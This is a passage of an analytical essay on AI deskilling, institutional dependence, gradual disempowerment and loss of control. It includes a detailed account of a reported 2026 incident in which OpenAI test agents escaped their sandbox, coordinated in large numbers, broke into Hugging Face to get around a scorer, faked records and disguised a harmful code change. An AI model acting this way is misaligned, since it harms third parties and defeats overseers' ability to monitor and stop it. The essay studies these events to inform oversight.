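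The 17-point gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by asking it for answers. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weak solvers stayed in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap narrowed to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was no longer clear. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

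In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from these scores that hints are harmless. Those who said they hadn't used it at all scored 89%, well above the 77% of the control group, who had no assistant. Since neither group used an assistant, those who chose not to were probably better or keener to begin with.

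These experiments took about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or grows with daily use. The AI group had also done fewer problems themselves, so they may have missed practice rather than lost a skill.

### Programmers, students and doctors

To study how people learn at work, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and they hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which people need to do when they supervise an AI programmer.

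Since nobody knew the library beforehand, the study tests whether people fail to learn and provides little evidence about forgetting. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of those told not to use it did so anyway. That much cheating in a withdrawal test would make people look more independent than they are, so for the main study Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

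*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 students to recall a line from the code they had just submitted. Among those who had worked without AI, 85% recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. This matters mainly because people who don't remember what is in their program will probably find it harder to notice errors in it.

Another student trial found the opposite effect, so AI help doesn't always weaken unaided skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI during the session added about a quarter of a standard deviation more. The students took the test without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules, though, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from AI to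 0.15 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains went mainly to students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Here too, however, the students chose how to use the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after they began using it routinely for other patients. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research and doesn't consider it established.

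*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
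| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Both studies may be right, because the loss may be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. But Pedersen and colleagues could have missed a lasting loss. AI gave their experienced doctors no measurable benefit, so those doctors may never have relied on it, and the 95% confidence interval for this group still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

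*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points while they used it, but their accuracy on the new items they judged alone right afterward was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

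Their accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Tiredness or a brief habit of relying on the chatbot may explain much of the larger fall. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no comparison group without AI, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

None of these studies has both a control group and years of use, which a firm answer about dependence would need. The randomised trials show that AI can reduce what people learn or how well they do immediately afterwards, but the evidence that it erodes existing skills is much weaker.

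### When institutions rely on AI

An institution may pass a withdrawal test that one of its employees fails, because a colleague can do the job without AI. Conversely, a bank may fail even if each of its twenty remaining clerks can work without AI, because it would need three hundred to get through a normal day without it.

Klarna went through something like an unplanned withdrawal test when service got worse after it replaced staff with AI. The company could still judge the work, had people to turn to, and still decided what good service meant, so it relied on AI without being dependent on it. But one company's ability to do without AI depends partly on other companies continuing to employ people. Klarna could plan to rehire only because people who knew how to serve customers were still looking for work. If every company had automated its customer service twenty years earlier, Klarna would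 have had to train beginners with hardly anyone left to teach them.

Dependence is harder to judge in research at AI companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index put the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026. The index measures how much work has moved to AI, but not whether Anthropic's staff could take the work back, how long they would need, or whether they can tell when Claude's research is wrong. Anthropic's own models also made the ratings, so the measurement itself depends on AI. A more informative test would give researchers a random sample of the projects that Claude leads and count how many they could explain and continue without it.

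Programmers already dislike working without AI. METR (2026) randomly decided, task by task, whether open-source developers in its study could use AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

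The refusals are not evidence that the developers couldn't program unaided. They had a median of ten years' experience, and most of them did complete tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The refusals do suggest that developers now give up more by working without AI. The people who rely on AI most are also the most likely to stay away from a withdrawal test, so a test on the remaining volunteers will underestimate dependence.

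An institution can keep all its skills and still depend on a supplier. Three companies supply most of the language models that businesses use through APIs. A single business may be able to switch within a day, and so not depend on any one of them, but if many businesses had to switch at once, they would have few alternatives.

### The case of calculators and matches

Most people can't light a fire without matches or a lighter, and few can work out a square root on paper. People don't generally regard this as a loss of control. They lost skills by relying on matches and calculators but became far more capable, because they could spend the time on something else. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let bookkeepers work on better tax strategies instead of adding up columns.

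On this view, we should measure how well people do with the tools they will actually have, and the withdrawal test measures how they do without them. It would show that modern engineers without computers are worse than the engineers of 1950, who were used to slide rules, even though modern engineers with computers design better bridges. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a doctor's unaided rate falls by six points but AI adds fourteen, her patients are better off as long as the AI is running. If it were switched off to keep her in practice, she would miss some adenomas that it would have helped her find.

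People also depend on one another all the time. Someone who can't grow food or make medicine relies on farmers and pharmacists, and is much better off than someone who has to do everything alone.

This argument is right about many uses of AI. It holds when people can tell whether the tool has worked, can easily get another, and don't need the lost skill to judge the tool or learn something harder, and when the tool doesn't influence what they want. Matches meet all these conditions. A dud match is obvious, many companies make matches, and people can tell whether a match has lit without knowing how to start a fire by rubbing sticks together.

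Most adults can check a calculator's answers. Someone who knows that 19 × 21 is about 400 will notice if she has pressed the wrong key, and she can confirm the answer on a calculator from another maker. The comparison between AI and calculators is less reassuring for children. Liu and colleagues point out that pupils who haven't mastered fractions can't go on to algebra, even if a machine could do the fractions for them.

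AI-assisted oversight only partly meets the conditions. If an AI critic reports that a bank's program pays out money when a customer enters a negative amount, an employee can test this by entering one. But if the critic reports nothing, she can check whether it missed something only by looking for faults herself, a skill she stops practising when a critic does it for her. A second critic may not help much, because different models make similar mistakes. And if all her information about a system comes from AI summaries, they will affect which problems she thinks are worth solving.

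A defender of the comparison could reply that unaided human checking will soon be worth so little that losing it won't matter. That may be true for some systems, but people would then have to trust the AI overseer without any way to check whether it is trustworthy, whereas they can check a calculator.

### An audit office that can't audit its AI

Suppose auditors at a national audit office used to find 60% of the serious errors in government accounts. The office then introduces an AI system that finds 70% in its first year and improves every year. The auditors now spend most of their time confirming what the AI has flagged, and they get worse at finding errors without it. These numbers are invented.

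To check the AI, the auditors take a random sample each year of the accounts that it has passed and examine them by hand. The AI has a blind spot. It passes every case in which an official has split a large contract into small ones to avoid competitive bidding, and the sample contains five such cases. If the auditors catch each one with probability s, independently of the others, their chance of catching at least one and so discovering the blind spot is

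1 − (1 − s)^5

| Year | Errors the AI finds | Errors auditors find alone (s) | Chance of discovering the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 84% | 41% | 93% |
| 4 | 89% | 33% | 86% |
| 5 | 92% | 26% | 78% |
| 6 | 94% | 20% | 67% |

If the office requires a 90% chance of discovering a blind spot like this, it first becomes unable to audit its AI in year 4. Anyone who looked only at the AI's results would see them improve from 84% to 89%.

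The office lost the ability to work without the AI even earlier. Suppose the law requires it to find at least half of all serious errors. The auditors could have done that alone in year 2 but not in year 3, so in year 3 the office could still check the AI but couldn't switch it off without falling below the legal minimum.

A larger sample would restore the 90% chance. By year 6 the sample would have to contain 11 split contracts instead of five, so the auditors would need to examine more than twice as many accounts. They may also work more slowly because they are out of practice. A larger sample would not help if they forgot how to recognise split contracts altogether. The formula also overstates the chance of detection if auditors with the same training all miss the same cases.

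The office's goals could change too. If auditors see only what the AI flags, they may stop thinking of contract splitting as an error, although nobody decided to tolerate it.

The office could have its auditors work without AI one day a week, then run the AI on the same accounts. This takes working time, but the office would still find every error that the AI would have found. The disagreements would also show which errors each side misses. If the practice kept the auditors at 45%, they would have a 95% chance each year of discovering the blind spot. They still couldn't meet the legal minimum by themselves, so the office would also need another fallback.

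### Warning signs and remedies

An institution should worry if it knows how well its staff do with AI but hasn't recently measured how well they do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people consistently did better with AI than they did alone afterwards. Those who had asked for AI help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but either way, an institution that looked only at assisted results would overestimate how well its staff do without AI.

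People's own impressions are not a reliable substitute for testing. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of their participants as having moved, over a month, from scepticism to believing that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fake news, but the participants as a whole got no better at spotting it in that time.

Growing agreement with the AI is harder to interpret. Signs of agreement in participants' conversations with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But Rani and colleagues had first removed the news items that the chatbot got wrong, so agreeing with it was sensible. Agreement is a better warning sign of dependence if it stays just as high when someone plants errors in the AI's answers.

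The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, since none of these studies randomly assigned long-term AI users to such practice. Pedersen and colleagues' results suggest that endoscopists can work normally again after a period with AI, which would make practice worthwhile even for people whose skills have already declined.

How people use AI in between may also matter. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, and the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, recommends that managers plan for engineers to keep learning. It points to "learning modes" that chatbots already offer, but doesn't report a trial of whether they work.

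Tests that forbid AI can at least identify who still has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. It linked a pattern in their practice records to slower improvement, except among users who had been on teams for two elite competitions. The proposed explanation is that qualifying for such contests takes real skill, so the teams include people who use AI to practise better but not those who use it instead of practising. The data are observational, and a test like this selects skilled people but may not help anyone else stay skilled.

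The case for a second supplier rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If each of two suppliers is unavailable one day in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, both will be unavailable one day in 10,000. If both rent computers in the same data centre and its failures cause all their outages, both will still be unavailable one day in a hundred. A second supplier also does not help people who can no longer judge either system's work.

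Planned outages are withdrawal tests for whole institutions, and no trial has tested them directly either. Their main advantage is that the institution chooses the day and can switch the AI back on if things go badly. An outage of an hour or two reveals little, because staff can put off difficult work until it ends. The audit office would learn more from a full week, especially if it could compare the results with its records from before it had AI or with a regional branch that never adopted it. A hospital can't take that risk with patients, but its doctors could review recordings of old examinations without AI, because missing a polyp in a recording harms nobody.

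## Judging whether control is lost, with one incident worked through

People often stay in control of others who do a job better than they could. Suppose two sisters inherit a shipping company. Neither can read a sea chart or a freight contract, so they hire a manager who can. He outcompetes them at every task in the business, but the company will still stop carrying coal if they want it to.

The main counterargument AI Impacts lists against the inferiority argument is the same point applied to software. Whether it holds depends on what keeps the manager under control and whether the same things would work on AI.

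### What keeps a manager in line

The sisters pay the manager partly in shares, and he wants a good reference for his next job. Developers also reward AI systems during training, but a system may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended, and it has no career to protect. The company that supplies it does have a reputation to protect, so incentives probably work better on the supplier than on the AI.

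If the manager steals from the sisters, they can sue him, and he may go to prison. A court can't imprison a program, but it can make the developer or operator pay if the law holds one of them responsible and someone can prove what the system did.

The sisters can also hire an auditor who knows as much about shipping as the manager. An AI auditor would be cheaper and could read every invoice. But different AI models often make the same mistakes, and an AI auditor might cooperate with the system it is checking. A human auditor could take a bribe, but would risk their career.

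The sisters can dismiss the manager if all else fails. Switching off an AI system is easier in one way, because it needs no notice. It is harder if the company depends on the system or the system has copied itself to other computers. A manager also needs a crew to carry out his orders, and some of them might refuse to sink a ship for the insurance money.

Owners don't have to know in advance exactly what they want. In an example from the newsletter Understanding AI, a chief executive sees the plans for a new factory and only then realises she forgot to ask for something. Understanding AI predicts that AI will take over tactical decisions, much as self-driving cars already decide when to brake, while people keep the strategic ones, such as what an army should attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit to how intelligent AI can become. AI may well become better than generals at choosing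 targets, but someone would still have to decide the purpose of the war.

All these safeguards rely on other people, including judges, auditors, crews and rival managers. The example shows that two people can control a far more capable person when the rest of society supports them. It is much weaker evidence that a society could control AI systems more capable than all its judges and auditors.

### Institutions that no longer need people

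Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever turns against them. They start from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are formal, such as elections, laws and customers' freedom to shop elsewhere. Institutions also depend on people, since governments need them to pay taxes and staff the army and civil service, and companies need them to do the work.

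AI could replace people in all these roles. A company that uses it gets work done more cheaply, and competitors have to follow. Governments can make decisions faster by automating their offices, and may fear falling behind other states if they don't. Every institution may become better at its job, but people lose the influence that came from institutions needing them.

Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending provide 72% of a government's revenue. A month-long general strike costs the government about 6% of its annual revenue, which gives it a strong reason to negotiate. Thirty years later, AI companies do most of the work and pay most of the tax, and people's wages and spending provide only 6% of revenue. The same strike now costs the government 0.5%. The country may be much richer and people still vote, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them. Companies that no longer need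 workers can also use their wealth to influence the law, so a loss of influence in one area can lead to losses in others.

This affects what we can count as part of the human side. A ministry run almost entirely by AI might outperform any rival AI system without responding to citizens. Its success would then not be evidence that people had kept control.

People can also have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Many oil-rich states are not democracies, but Norway is, even though it gets much of its revenue from oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so formal controls may survive if they are firmly in place beforehand. But pensioners' votes count because human officials and judges enforce election law, and AI could replace them as well.

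*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption could be wrong, because people who are losing jobs and influence may vote to restrict AI while their votes still count. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats AI systems gaining power and people losing it as separate matters. For example, he counts money as a form of power, and AI systems could earn a lot of it by producing new things without making people poorer. He writes that it would take more work to show that radical disempowerment is likely.

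Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that markets punish badly controlled AI doesn't help much here. It applies when customers leave a company because its AI makes costly mistakes, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the AI does what the company wants, and customers leave the company that kept its human staff. The weakest part of the scenario is that we know little about how much of people's influence comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself calls for more research and data.

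### Why Aguirre expects AI to absorb power

Aguirre's argument concerns much more capable AI. He makes it in *Control Inversion* (2025), where he requires five properties for meaningful human control.

1. People can understand the system.
2. They can change its goals.
3. They can set limits on its behaviour.
4. They can override its decisions.
5. They can shut it down in an emergency.

The sisters have the last four over their manager, and they understand him well enough. Aguirre thinks this level of control over a superintelligent system is essentially unattainable. He regards control as a contest between people and the system, and thinks that if the system is faster and better at strategy, people will be unable to keep the limits they set at the start.

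He thinks people would be too slow to control even a perfectly aligned system. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of the staff at her fast-growing company, so six minutes spent on a decision is five hours for them. If the company faces one important decision an hour, she can make one in five, and once it has grown tenfold, one in fifty. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, explains that the company then starts to work around her. This can happen without a rebellion, because employees who want the company to succeed have good reason not to wait for her.

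Aguirre also doubts that developers would take the necessary care. They are racing one another, delegation saves money, and AI systems might spread without permission. He concludes that the winner of the race wouldn't control superintelligence for long, if at all.

Organising doesn't remove people's disadvantage, because AI systems can organise too. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups much larger and more effective than human ones. A regulator with a thousand staff would then face the same problem as the slow executive.

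She could, however, appoint fast deputies, tell them which decisions to bring to her, and set spending limits that apply while she is thinking. People could use AI overseers in the same way. Aguirre's point about speed therefore depends on whether AI-assisted oversight works when the gap in ability is very large, and the experiments so far are not encouraging.

His point about the contest has a different weakness. If superintelligence means AI that outperforms organised humanity at everything, that includes the contest for control, so the point is true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people acting with AI was also true by definition, but in favour of humans. Neither definition settles whether anyone will build such a system or how much it could access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to limit its access because uncontrolled systems are bad for business, while Aguirre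 expects competition to weaken those limits. Both could be right about different systems. A company will drop an AI that loses money, but it may keep a profitable one that its staff understand less every year.

Aguirre allows for one way to build superintelligence that people control. Developers would prove the system's properties mathematically and expand its abilities slowly, with extreme care. He says this would need a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

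### The Hugging Face incident

Humans who are outcompeted by AI lose control when nobody on the human side can notice what the AI is doing, decide how to respond, and act in time. We can check each of these three steps using the dates from an incident in July 2026.

To test how well its models could exploit security flaws, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Without being told to, they found a way onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

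According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of those 700 ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

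Hugging Face could lose control of its internal systems, and OpenAI could lose control of its test agents. Everyone else had an interest in whether anyone could stop the agents.

On the AI side, the right unit is the collective. METR found that the agents together reached some milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The incident is much better evidence that copies of a model can work as an organisation than any test of single agents, though the agents also had conflicts and duplicated work.

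The agents were also badly mistaken about how they would be scored. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked a company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't perform.

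### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What alerted them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A security monitoring tool | Traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | A server failure and an alert | Took the server offline, fixed some flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | AI that sorts security warnings | Cut off the agents' access |
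| 19 July | OpenAI | A security monitoring tool | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Both companies | Stolen credentials that both had found | Linked the two investigations, and OpenAI blocked the test |

The agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this. They did so again on 8 July, one day after testing resumed, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its repairs had failed. Security leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the message board when they dealt with the server failure. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

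Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July and asked the company to revoke them, which Hugging Face said it had already done. OpenAI told the public about the link between its agents and the attack on 21 July.

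### One engineer

The agents would have outcompeted an engineer working alone at Hugging Face that weekend. In just under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of the company's machines to having administrator access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. At one minute per event, the engineer would need about seven working weeks to read them.

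She could have cut off access without reading them all, because stopping an intruder takes less skill than reconstructing what it did. But she would first have had to notice the attack among all the other warnings, on a Saturday. It is reasonable to say she would have lost control of the systems she managed that weekend.

The engineers on call at OpenAI on 27 June, by contrast, had received a correct alarm from their tool and traced it to the right test. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. They made this poor decision with the necessary information and authority, and no AI had outwitted them at that point.

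### Each company with its AI

Hugging Face lost control of part of its internal systems for about two days and then regained it. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and data it hosts. It therefore kept control of what mattered most to its users, even though the agents had got through its defences.

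AI did a large part of this work. It picked out the signals that revealed the attack and analysed the records in hours, which would usually take days. We can't tell how much the people added, because nobody ran the same defence without them. The people did decide what to shut down and rebuild, and the exchange between staff at the two companies on 20 July settled who was responsible.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. By the three questions on dependence, Hugging Face relied on AI without depending on it, because it could replace one model with another and could have done the analysis more slowly by older methods. A smaller company without computers suitable for such a model might not have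 been able to switch.

OpenAI lost control of its test agents for longer than Hugging Face lost control of its systems. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but for much of July it didn't know that it needed to. In the loop of sensing, deciding and acting, its sensing failed repeatedly and its deciding failed on 27 June, but acting worked once the company tried it.

Even then, the agents made progress while people were responding. In the five and a half hours between the alarm on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents gained administrator access to more of OpenAI's research systems and read stored credentials, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

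OpenAI then paused work on the models. By 23 July it had reported that every job involving that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too. The pause caused fairly little disruption, because only a few employees used the model and no product relied on it. Pausing a model that does much of a company's work would be a harder test of whether people can still stop it.

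OpenAI says that the AI monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for. If the estimate is right, OpenAI lost control with the tools it used but would have kept control with the tools it could have used.

The incident also tests the claim that markets punish poorly controlled AI. The main victim was another company, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products, so those customers had little direct reason to leave. Bad publicity can lead a market to punish a developer for harming other companies, but most of the punishment would probably have to come from courts or regulators.

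### The wider set of institutions

Together, the institutions kept control. Hugging Face could shut the agents out and OpenAI could switch them off, so the incident wasn't loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was probably a deviation, since it did some harm but the companies could contain it.

It is less clear how much credit Hugging Face deserves for ending the attack. Many agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, ended early on 12 July, before the company cut off access. METR doesn't know why. The attack might have been harder to stop if those runs had continued.

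It also took nine days from the start of the attack to find out whose agents they were. Until then, Hugging Face could protect itself but could not get the agents switched off. If the agents had attacked a second company in the meantime, that company would have had to defend itself too.

Other institutions helped mainly after the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaws. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the US law against computer fraud. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed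 OpenAI had no malicious intent, and that questions about liability remain open. The courts are therefore available as a safeguard, but nobody yet knows how they would treat an attack that no person intended.

OpenAI limited what outside investigators could check. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. OpenAI shared more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning, and raised the limits on AI use when the investigators asked. But it chose the dates they could examine, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation.

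They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check properly. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, but says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. People could check the agents' conduct with AI help, but they had to take part of the result on trust.

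### What the case cannot show about stronger AI

The agents weren't trying to avoid shutdown. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries made by the agents, but those it found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer. An AI system that wanted to deceive human investigators might have left much less evidence.

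Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, makes this point in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks the agents could have hidden far better if they had been trying to fool people. Compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to run a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. These are her judgements, and no measurement supports the "half of the way" figure. One commenter thought most of the possible routes to a takeover he or she listed would still be unavailable in six months. But even a sceptic can accept that the companies' success in July is weak evidence of how they would do against opponents who hide from people.

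Control also depends on speed. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, and expects them to pause it if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. An hour would have been fast enough against agents that needed almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Agents ten times as fast would need about 78 minutes. Agents fifty times as fast, like the slow executive's staff, would need about 16, so people would have to rely on automatic shutdown. OpenAI says it is working on a system that ends a test if staff don't respond quickly.

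The case also doesn't show how the models would have behaved with their usual safeguards. In follow-up tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and a more capable model might respond differently.

We can also study only the incidents that somebody notices. This one involved hundreds of agents, a server failure and a victim that published its findings. If a few agents had done something similar more quietly, it might never have been reported, so we can't estimate from this case how often companies catch such behaviour.

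Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would take years, and the AI might do what its owners wanted throughout. No alarm would go off, and no single company would have an intruder to remove. We therefore can't judge from how quickly OpenAI and Hugging Face responded in July whether people would notice that their institutions no longer depended on them.
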